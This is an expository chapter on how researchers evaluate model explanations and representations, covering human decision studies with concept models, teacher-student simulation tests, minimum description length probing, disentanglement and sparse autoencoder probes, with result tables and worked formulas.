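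### Whether the concepts help people decide

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies to test whether these models improve people's decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and see the answer update.

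| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped significantly. For sparrows, both versions with concepts helped significantly, but the model's answer alone did not. The concepts did not produce significantly better decisions overall than the answer alone in either study. They did help with emails that the model got wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

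About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The others mostly changed concepts that had been wrongly detected. In the sparrow study, they altered 33% of those and 5% of the correct ones. Excluding the people who never intervened raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. Those who chose to intervene may have been more careful people. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But the emails were a different task, with vaguer concepts such as "time pressure".

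The sparrow study tested the design under favourable conditions. The researchers chose CUB photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. They also trained the two parts of the model independently, so the label predictor could not learn to read extra information from the scores. A model trained jointly on the standard CUB labels might show people a "striped chest" score that it had inferred from the head, and correcting that score could make the answer worse.

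## Whether explanations help a learner manage with less data

If an explanation conveys how a model works, a learner who has it should need fewer examples to imitate the model. Someone who sees only photographs and the husky classifier's answers may need dozens of examples to suspect that the classifier relies on snow. If the snow is highlighted in every picture, a handful might be enough. Researchers can therefore judge explanations by how much they reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The learner is usually another neural network, because a network can train on thousands of examples, while the people in Hase and Bansal's experiment studied no more than 32.

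### The teacher-student test

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) developed a version of this test that later researchers adopted. They compare it to applying for graduate school. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to learn what the admissions committee wants, and will learn faster if each outcome comes with a reason. A stock reply about the number of applicants won't help, because it fits every rejection.

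In the test, the model to be explained is the teacher and the learner is the student:

1. The researchers run the teacher on n inputs and record its outputs, including the wrong ones.
2. An explanation method produces an explanation of each output.
3. The researchers train one student on the inputs and outputs alone, and an identical student on the inputs, outputs and explanations.
4. Both students predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs, without any explanations.
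5. The researchers compare the two students' simulation accuracy.

The formula for simulation accuracy is

A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}].

Here f_S(x) is the student's output for input x and f_T(x) is the teacher's. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over the test inputs. If the student with explanations matches the teacher on 84 of 100 inputs and the student without them matches on 81, the explanations raise agreement by three percentage points. Repeating the test with different values of n shows how many fewer examples a student needs when it has explanations.

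Withholding the explanations in step 4 prevents leakage, as it does in tests with people. Otherwise a student could get every answer from the position of the highlighted words, for example if the explanations highlighted the first words for a positive output and later words for a negative one.

Another loophole is to use a list of all the teacher's weights as the explanation. The list is complete, and a student that copied it would match the teacher every time, but no person could understand it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words. They also include students with a different architecture from the teacher's, which could not use its weights directly.

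### Two ways of using the same highlights

In Pruthi and colleagues' first experiment, the teachers were people who had labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that justified each label. The student was BERT-base, an early Google language model, and it used the highlights in one of two ways. Attention regularisation adds a penalty during training when the student's attention weights differ from the highlights. Multitask learning trains the student to predict both the label and the highlighted words.

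| Student | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Multitask learning | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

With attention regularisation, the student did slightly better on 600 highlighted reviews than the plain student did on 1,200, so the highlights roughly halved the data it needed. With multitask learning, the same highlights gave no benefit at 600 reviews and a gain of only 1.4 points at 1,200. A researcher who had tried only multitask learning on the smallest set would have concluded that the highlights were useless. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and how the student uses it.

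The same thing happened when the students answered questions about a passage. The explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. A student trained to direct its attention along these links reached an F1 score of 49.6 with 1,500 examples, while the plain student reached 49.0 with 2,500. Multitask learning again made almost no difference.

To check that the score tracks quality, Pruthi and colleagues randomly removed a growing share of the human highlights. The student's accuracy fell as they removed more, with a correlation of −0.72, so the test can detect one simple kind of damage. The result is not evidence about faithfulness, because people supplied both the labels and the highlights, and the highlights therefore did not explain any model's predictions.

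### Ranking attribution methods

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base classifier that classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven feature attribution methods, using each to highlight the top 10% of words so that every method provided the same amount of information. The methods often highlighted different words. LIME's highlights and those based on the teacher's attention weights overlapped by only 15%, compared with 10% for words chosen at random.

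The table shows simulation accuracy for two students, along with the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of the same highlights. The BERT-base student used attention regularisation. The simpler student, an older type of network, had no attention mechanism, so it used multitask learning. Layer conductance measures how strongly each word acts through one layer of the teacher.

| Highlights | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | Simpler student, 4,000 reviews | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
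|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Position code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | **0.06** | **0.32** |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.5% | **79.5%** | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Attention | **93.9%** | **95.2%** | 78.1% | 0.11 | 0.28 |

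The BERT-base student needed about a quarter as much data when it was given attention highlights. Without explanations, it needed 4,000 reviews to reach 93.6% and 8,000 to reach 94.9%. Attention highlights also helped the student that has no attention mechanism, so their benefit does not seem to come only from attention regularisation favouring them.

LIME ranked first on sufficiency and comprehensiveness but did not help the BERT-base student. Pruthi and colleagues attribute its high scores to the fact that LIME learns from altered copies of the text similar to those both measures use to test the teacher.

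Rankings also varied from student to student. Pruthi and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and found an average of 0.52 across all pairs of students and learning methods. They recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

They also conclude that a position code does not beat having no explanation. That holds for the BERT-base results above, but the simpler student scored six points higher with the code than with no explanation, and random words helped too. These gains may be due to chance. Still, LIME did no better than the position code with this student, so an attribution method should have to beat meaningless highlights as well as no highlights.

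### Learning the task or learning the teacher

A student can come to agree with the teacher by getting better at the task, without learning how the teacher works. Suppose the teacher is the husky classifier and an unfaithful method highlights the animal's head in every picture. If the test photographs show wolves in snow and huskies on grass, a student that learns to judge by the head will match the teacher almost every time, and the false explanation will have helped it do so with less data. Their answers would differ only on pictures such as a husky in snow.

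The film-review results don't rule this out. A student that always gave the correct sentiment would match the teacher on 93.5% of reviews. The simpler student never reached that level, so its gains could all have come from better knowledge of film reviews.

The strongest students did pass it. As in the ConSim test, the score combines c and w, the shares of the teacher's correct and wrong answers that a student matches:

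A = 0.935c + 0.065w.

With 8,000 reviews, multitask learning and attention highlights, the BERT-base student scored 96.6%. Since c cannot exceed 1, w must be at least (0.966 − 0.935)/0.065, or 48%. For the student without explanations, which scored 94.9%, the minimum is 22%. Both minimums assume that the teacher was equally accurate on the students' test reviews. The attention highlights may have conveyed something about the teacher's mistakes, but because these are only minimums, researchers would need to report accuracy on the teacher's errors separately to confirm it.

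### Explanations optimised for teaching

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, used the teacher-student score to improve explanations as well as to evaluate them. Their explainer takes the teacher's attention heads, each of which produces its own set of attention weights, and learns how much each head should count. Training alternates between two steps:

- The student changes its parameters to reduce L_sim + β·L_expl, where L_sim measures its disagreement with the teacher's outputs, L_expl measures the mismatch between its explanations and the teacher's, and β sets the balance.
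- The explainer changes the weights on the heads to reduce the student's L_sim on other examples, where the student has no explanations.

The teacher itself doesn't change. The table gives the median simulation accuracy of five students on film reviews.

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
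| Average of all attention heads | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Learned combination of heads | **91.5%** | **92.6%** | **92.8%** |

Students trained on 500 reviews with the learned explanations did better than students trained on 2,000 reviews without them. The benefit was much smaller for photographs of 100 kinds of object, where the explanations raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.1% with 2,250 training pictures and from 85.2% to 86.0% with 9,000.

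Integrated Gradients was among the better methods in Pruthi and colleagues' test, but in Fernandes and colleagues' test it made students worse at two of the three sizes. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this happened because they passed on the scores for all words instead of highlighting only the top few. If so, a minor processing choice can determine whether a method appears to help.

The learned explanations also resembled human highlights more closely than the other methods' did, although training used no human highlights. Fernandes and colleagues take this as evidence that the teaching score is a good proxy for plausibility. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the training objective rewards whatever helps the student, whether or not the teacher relied on it. But the explainer can only reweight the teacher's own attention, which limits how unfaithful its explanations can be.

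### Machine students and human ones

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on 30 online workers. Each worker studied 40 reviews with the teacher's outputs and highlights, then predicted its outputs for 20 more without highlights. The teacher was wrong on half the reviews. Workers who had seen attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, only a very large difference could have reached significance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the method that helped the networks most also helps people.

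*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found better agreement between networks and people on tasks where explanations made a larger difference. In one task, both received an input, a model's output and an explanation, and had to decide whether increasing one feature would raise the output. The explanations stayed available during the test, so the results show how much of the answer an explanation contains rather than what a learner retains from it.

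| Explanation | Network after 4 examples | Network after 1,000 examples | People after 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Shapley values | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| LIME | **92.9%** | **99.7%** | **69.4%** |

LIME was best for both, and the network needed only four examples to use it. People scored 30 points lower than the fully trained network, and their results varied widely because some worked out how to use LIME and others did not. Chen and colleagues recommend using networks to screen explanations before a human study, but they warn that a network's accuracy does not measure usefulness to people and that small differences between methods may not carry over to people. This warning applies to Pruthi and colleagues' results with 1,000 reviews, where the best and worst attribution methods differed by only 2.6 points for the BERT-base student.

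### Trained students and language-model judges

A student learns from explanations during training, whereas the simulators in tests such as ConSim read them in the prompt. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two approaches on three language models that answered questions about encyclopedia passages. In the judge-based test, GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. In the teacher-student test, a smaller language model learned to imitate either the teacher's answers alone or its answers and explanations. It then answered new questions about the passage, with no explanation from the teacher.

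The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly matching answers.

| Explanation | Llama: judge | Llama: student | Mistral: judge | Mistral: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

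Quoting the most important sentence helped the judge a great deal but did not help the student. Hong and Roth conclude that the judge measures whether an explanation is immediately useful, while the student measures whether it provides something to learn. A simpler reason may be that the quoted sentence gives the judge part of a passage it lacks. The judge's prompts, as printed in the paper, contain the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, which the student has in full. The quoted sentence may include the answer to the second question. A randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's score for Llama by only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered, but the important sentence may also be more likely to answer a related question.

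The gains from step-by-step reasoning have a similar weakness. The judge kept 79–98% of the gain when it read a different model's reasoning instead of the target model's own. Hong and Roth accept that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the target model.

The student might have done better if it had used the same explanations in another way. It learned by imitating their text, which resembles the multitask learning that failed on question answering in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment.

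### Concept labels as extra training information

Concept bottleneck models offer a related test, because their training examples come with concept labels as well as answers. Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that these models could match an ordinary network with fewer training images, especially on knee X-rays. The researchers counted images rather than labels. Labelling an image with ten concepts takes an expert more work than giving only a diagnosis, so needing fewer images does not always mean less work.

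Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, studied this effect on a small medical dataset of 199 microscope slides showing four classes of childhood brain tumour. Their model learned five concepts about tissue appearance, such as dead tissue and cell density, and five about biomarkers. GPT-4 extracted the tissue concepts from pathology reports. The comparison model had a similar design but no concepts. They scored both models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

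| Training cases | With concepts | Without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7 | 56.4 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 150 | 84.6 | 72.7 |

With all 164 training cases, the gap narrowed, and a version with only the biomarker concepts scored highest, at 81.7. In the paper's main comparison, which used the full training sets, the model without concepts scored higher, 79.9 to 77.3.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why concepts should help most when data are scarce. Requiring a network to predict the concepts rules out many functions that would fit a few training cases by luck, but it may also rule out the best function for the diagnosis. As the number of cases grows, the benefit shrinks, while any harm from excluding the best function stays the same.

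The measurements fit this account but are too noisy to confirm it. The model without concepts got worse when its training set grew from 100 cases to 150, and the model with concepts got worse when it grew from 150 to 164. At 50 cases, the standard deviation across five random subsets was 11.7 points with concepts and 22.0 without. The inputs also differed, since the model without concepts read the pathology reports as well as the slides.

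Even a reliable gain would not show that the model diagnoses tumours from its concepts. The model also uses a list of unnamed numbers attached to each concept score, and other information that bypasses the concepts entirely. When Wang and colleagues passed on only the biomarker concept scores, macro-F1 fell from 74.9 to 41.5. Learning the concepts may have improved the network's internal representation, but much of its performance depended on information outside those scores.

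Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, tried to save concept labels instead of cases. Every patient in their training data had a diagnosis, but only some had concept labels, such as whether a lump has a spiky edge. For the others, the model used known frequencies. If 60% of malignant lumps have spiky edges, its average prediction for malignant lumps should be near 60%. They also set the starting weight of each concept k in the diagnosis to

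w_k = logit P(malignant | k present) − logit P(malignant | k absent),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If 80% of lumps with spiky edges are malignant and 20% of the others are, the weight starts at 1.39 − (−1.39) = 2.77.

The table shows AUC (0.5 for guessing), averaged over training runs in which 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of patients had concept labels.

| Type of image | Concepts: standard model | Concepts: with frequencies | Diagnosis: standard model | Diagnosis: with frequencies |
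|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.615 | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Lung nodules | 0.547 | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.773 |

The starting weights contributed most of the improvement in concepts for the breast images. However, the method used more labels than these percentages include, because Ma and Gilhuijs calculated the frequencies from concept labels for the training patients. Frequencies based on general radiological knowledge don't require those labels and worked nearly as well, with concept AUCs of 0.681, 0.726 and 0.626.

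For breast images, the standard model diagnosed almost as well as the improved one, even though its concept predictions were not far above chance. Its concept scores must have carried information about the diagnosis that didn't match the concepts they were named for, which is another case of leakage. An evaluation based only on how much data the model needs for an accurate diagnosis would not have shown this difference between the two models.

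Ma and Gilhuijs also trained the improved model with 10% of the concept labels and then corrected its wrong concept predictions. Diagnosis AUC rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, so the model diagnosed breast masses almost as well before its concept predictions were corrected.

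## How many labels it takes to read a concept from a model

Researchers also judge a model's internal representation of an input by data efficiency, meaning how few labelled examples a probe needs to detect a concept. The representation can be the model's activations or the SAE features computed from them. The probe receives only the representation of each input and a label for whether the concept is present, whereas the learner in a teacher-student test receives explanations. If one number in the husky classifier's activations is high whenever there is snow, a probe can learn to detect snow from a handful of labelled photographs. If the classifier spreads the same information over hundreds of numbers that also vary with the lighting and the animal's pose, the probe may need thousands. The number of labels needed is therefore a proxy for how directly the representation encodes the concept.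 Like any probing result, it can't show whether the model uses the concept.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

Most probing studies report accuracy after training on all the available labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that this accuracy can be uninformative. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with three layers. Layer 0 represents each word on its own, while layers 1 and 2 take the rest of the sentence into account. They trained probes on about 950,000 labelled words to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb.

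For comparison, they used a control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. It gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "snow" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo's training wouldn't lead it to group words by these tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
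|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is probably because layer 0 identifies each word well, which is all the random task requires, whereas the real tag of a word such as "run" depends on its sentence. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 0 represents the meaningless tags better than parts of speech. But the code lengths in the last two columns, which also count how hard the tags were to learn, are shorter for the real tags.

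### Description length

To define code length, Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the inputs and their labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which a probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive. In the version called the online code, the two agree in advance on a type of probe and a way to train it, then proceed in blocks:

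1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | their inputs, probe trained on all earlier blocks),

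where the sum covers every block after the first. Suppose two representations of 16 photographs have yes/no labels for snow, and the sender uses blocks of four, four and eight. For simplicity, the probe gives the same probability to the correct label of every photograph in a block.

| Photographs | Labels already sent | A: probability of correct label | A: bits | B: probability of correct label | B: bits |
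|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 2.58 |
| Total | | | **5.88** | | **10.58** |

After training on all 16 photographs, both probes might give the correct label a probability of 0.95, so a final test would show no difference between them. The code for A is shorter because its probe needed fewer labels to reach that probability.

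A second version, the variational code, adds length for the probe's parameters instead of for slow learning. Its training procedure removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and ended with 33 and 49 for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar lengths, which supports Voita and Titov's view that the amount of data and the size of probe needed both reflect how regularly a representation encodes the labels.

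Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs tested on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight, while code length was always shorter on the real one. Changing only the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length.

In another control, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's layer 0 but replaced everything above it with random matrices. Probes on the first random layer still identified 95.7% of parts of speech in a second collection of text, compared with 97.8% for the trained layer. The code for the random layer was about 50% longer, at 294 kilobits against 192. The random layer also led to almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%), but readers can easily miss this when both accuracies are above 95%. Neither accuracy measures how many labels the probe needed.

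### The number of labels for a set standard

Description length also has a weakness, because the representation it favors can depend on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label indicates whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. One representation is the label itself, flipped at random in, say, 20% of cases. A probe that copies it is right 80% of the time from the start and never improves. The other representation is the original string. A suitable probe can predict little from it at first, but once it has seen somewhat more examples than the string has digits, it can almost certainly work out the rule and make no more errors. The first representation therefore has the shorter description length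 on a small dataset, and the second has the shorter one on a large dataset.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the standard of performance instead of the amount of data. Let L(n) be the probe's average loss on new examples after training on n labelled ones, where the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct label. For a chosen threshold ε, they define

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

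surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over all n from 1 upwards.

Suppose the loss after one, two, three and four examples is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and stays low afterwards. With ε = 0.2, the sample complexity is 4 and the surplus is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1. The surplus also reflects how far the probe's loss exceeded ε before reaching it.

They tested three representations of handwritten digits. The losses and code lengths use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

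| Representation | Loss after 60 labels | Loss after 31,936 labels | Code length for 60 labels | Code length for 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs of objects | 0.88 | **0.05** | 123 | **2,165** | **3,395** |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 147 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Network trained to compress and rebuild digits | **0.70** | 0.13 | **94** | 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

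With 60 labels, the compression network scores best on both loss and code length, but it has the highest loss of the three when labels are plentiful. Sample complexity avoids this premature choice because, with 60 labels, it can only be reported as "more than 60" for all three.

The same reversal occurred on ELMo. With 461 labelled words, code length favoured layer 0, but with 474,838 it favoured layer 1, as in Voita and Titov's experiment. Code length may be stable across probe designs and random seeds, but the layer it favours can still change with the amount of data.

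Researchers still have to choose the loss threshold ε, and their choice can determine which representation ranks best. In the example with strings, a probe trained on the flipped label can never bring the loss below about 0.50. It needs very few examples to reach a threshold of 0.6, but no number of examples is enough to reach 0.4. Whitney and colleagues suggest taking the threshold from the application, or from the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. The result also depends on the type of probe.

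### A ratio that rewards bad representations

A simpler measure compares accuracy at two sizes of training set. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, defined

statistical efficiency = accuracy with 100 labelled examples / accuracy with 10,000 labelled examples.

A value near 1 means that the probe learned little more after the first 100 examples. This can happen because the representation is clear or because it contains little to learn, as these made-up figures for a task with ten classes show.

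| Representation | Accuracy with 100 labels | Accuracy with 10,000 labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

B is more accurate than A at both sizes but has a lower ratio. Noise has the highest ratio, because its accuracy stays at chance however many labels are used. The ratio is meaningful only when comparing representations that reach about the same accuracy with plentiful data, or when reported alongside the two accuracies.

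### The dispute over disentangled representations

Locatello and colleagues used this ratio to test whether disentangled representations reduce the number of labels that later tasks need, as many researchers had long expected. A disentangled representation keeps the factors that vary in the data separate. In pictures of simple objects, these factors might be shape, size, colour and position, and changing an object's colour would change one number and leave the rest the same.

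Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods that try to separate factors, such as an object's shape, without labels. They then trained simple classifiers to recover each factor from the models' representations. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher statistical efficiency. The researchers advise caution about this result because the methods often failed to separate the factors, and representations learned with labels might behave differently.

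A few months later, *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reported the opposite. (Locatello was an author of both papers.) The study used puzzles like those in some intelligence tests, each a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One to three factors stay the same along every row. For example, a row might contain three different shapes that are all red. The solver must identify these factors and choose the missing picture from six candidates.

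The researchers trained 3,600 puzzle-solving networks on 360 representations and recorded accuracy at seven points between 1,000 and 100,000 training steps. Up to about 20,000 steps, networks with more disentangled representations were clearly more accurate. By 100,000 steps this advantage had largely disappeared, and accuracy depended more on whether the representation kept enough information to rebuild the picture. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles, which is few only relative to the full training run.

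The tasks can explain part of the disagreement. To recover an object's colour from a tangled representation, a classifier only has to learn one combination of the numbers. To solve a puzzle, a network has to detect that the colour is the same in three pictures while the shape and position differ. If moving an object also changes the numbers that carry its colour, those numbers will differ between pictures of the same colour. The network must then learn to separate colour from position before it can compare colours, which is unnecessary if the representation already keeps them separate.

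The choice of measure also matters. Van Steenkiste and colleagues looked at accuracy early in training, whereas Locatello and colleagues divided early accuracy by later accuracy. If disentanglement raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60 with 100 labels and from 0.60 to 0.90 with 10,000, the ratio is 0.67 with or without disentanglement, so it doesn't show the benefit. On some of their image datasets, Locatello and colleagues did find that most disentanglement scores rose with accuracy itself, but they could not tell whether disentanglement was the cause.

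The result also depends on how disentanglement is defined. In the puzzle experiment, early accuracy rose most clearly with scores that measure whether each number depends on only one factor, and was only weakly related to scores that measure whether each factor is encoded in only one number. No experiment has varied the task and the measure separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

### Sparse autoencoders with few labels

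Similarly, if an SAE has a feature for "snow", a probe that reads SAE features should need fewer labels than one that reads raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes/no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, at the last token of each text.

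To build the SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a weighted sum of those features. The baselines were five standard probes on the raw activations, ranging from a weighted sum to a small neural network. The researchers then simulated someone who tries every available probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared the test AUC of the chosen probe with and without SAE probes among the options.

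Researchers repeated the comparison with 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement at any size. It also didn't help when one answer was rare or when some of the training labels were wrong. SAE probes scored best on the validation data for some questions, up to 40 of the 113 in some settings, but choosing them did not improve the average result on new data.

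One reason may be that the SAE probe uses its labels to find the right features. An SAE with 16,000 features has many that differ between two small groups of texts by chance. A person who could find "snow" by reading the features' descriptions might need no labels for this step, but Kantamneni and colleagues always used labels to select features first. In three tests on altered texts, they then used descriptions to discard irrelevant features. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of these tests. They also note that even a model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage.

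A single SAE feature did have an advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and they disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, a feature that responds to bad grammar agreed with the language models far more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did. The SAE learned the feature without those labels, so their mistakes had less chance to affect it. But researchers could also have found the mislabelled sentences with an ordinary probe.

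### Results from 2026

Several later papers report that SAE features work well with few labels. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team behind the Qwen language models built a detector of toxic text without training a probe at all. For each feature f, they calculated

Δ_f = share of toxic texts that activate f − share of clean texts that activate f.

The detector used up to ten features with the largest differences and classified a text as toxic if any of them was active on any token. Its F1 score on English exceeded 0.90 when the features were chosen using 4,000 texts. With a tenth of that data, it kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over 13 languages.

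This figure is related to the statistical-efficiency ratio and has the same weakness. A rule that only chooses a few features requires little training, so its score may level off early whether or not the rule is any good. The F1 score shows that this rule is good, at least in English. But *Qwen-Scope* compares the detector only with the same detector given more data, so the result does not show that a probe on raw activations would have needed more labels. The paper also reports scores from whichever layer did best on the test texts in each language, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

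Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, changed what the SAE learns from. Most SAEs encode one token at a time, whereas theirs encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Cross-Chunk, has to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, which should favour features for the subject matter over features for particular words. Probes then learned to sort research papers into eight fields from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 256 labelled papers per field. The score is

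low-label score = (1 / log₂ 256) × area under the curve of accuracy against log₂(labels per field).

The score uses the logarithm of the number of labels, so going from one label to two counts as much as going from 128 to 256, and performance with very few labels counts heavily. Cross-Chunk scored highest and also did best on papers from later years, sorting 82.9% of them correctly. The test compared it with other SAEs trained on the same billion tokens. The label count excludes those tokens, some of which came from the same kind of research papers.

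*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced a design that learns to stretch and rotate the activations before looking for features in them. It clearly outperformed existing SAEs on SAEBench, a general set of SAE tests, but its gains on the benchmark built from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets were "marginal". A marginal gain over other SAEs is not enough to support the paper's claim that improved SAEs have answered the earlier objections, since the objection was that SAEs add nothing to ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight improvement over time that could have been chance.

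These findings are compatible because each compares SAE features with something different.

| Source | What the SAE features competed against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | The best of five probes on raw activations | No average gain with 2 to 1,024 examples |
| *Qwen-Scope* | The same detector with ten times the data | About 99% of performance kept |
| Wang and colleagues | Other SAEs, with the same labels | Cross-Chunk best with few labels |
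| Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues | Existing SAEs | Clear gains on SAEBench, marginal ones on the 113 datasets |

Even if an SAE keeps its performance with a tenth of the data and beats every other SAE, a plain probe on the raw activations might do as well. Only the first row tests whether someone with access to the model would need fewer labels if they used SAE features.

Kantamneni and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline can substantially change how well a method appears to perform. Their SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole text.

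Their probes also needed no more labels to learn from raw activations than from features that people can describe, even though nobody can look at a raw activation and see what it stands for. Needing few labels is therefore evidence that a concept is easy for a probe to extract, which is a weaker property than being easy for a person to understand.

### Stable scores and unstable features

SAEs need a great deal of unlabelled text to train, and a good probing score does not show that they have had enough. Work from October 2026 found that SAE performance scores can level off before the features become reproducible, meaning that a second SAE trained separately on the same model learns the same ones.

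Two SAEs can get the same score even if they divide a concept into different features. Suppose one learns a single feature for snow, while the other learns one for snow on the ground and one for falling snow. A probe that adds up the second SAE's two features can detect snow as accurately as a probe on the first, with about as few labels. But only the second SAE would give a researcher grounds to report that the model has a separate concept of falling snow.

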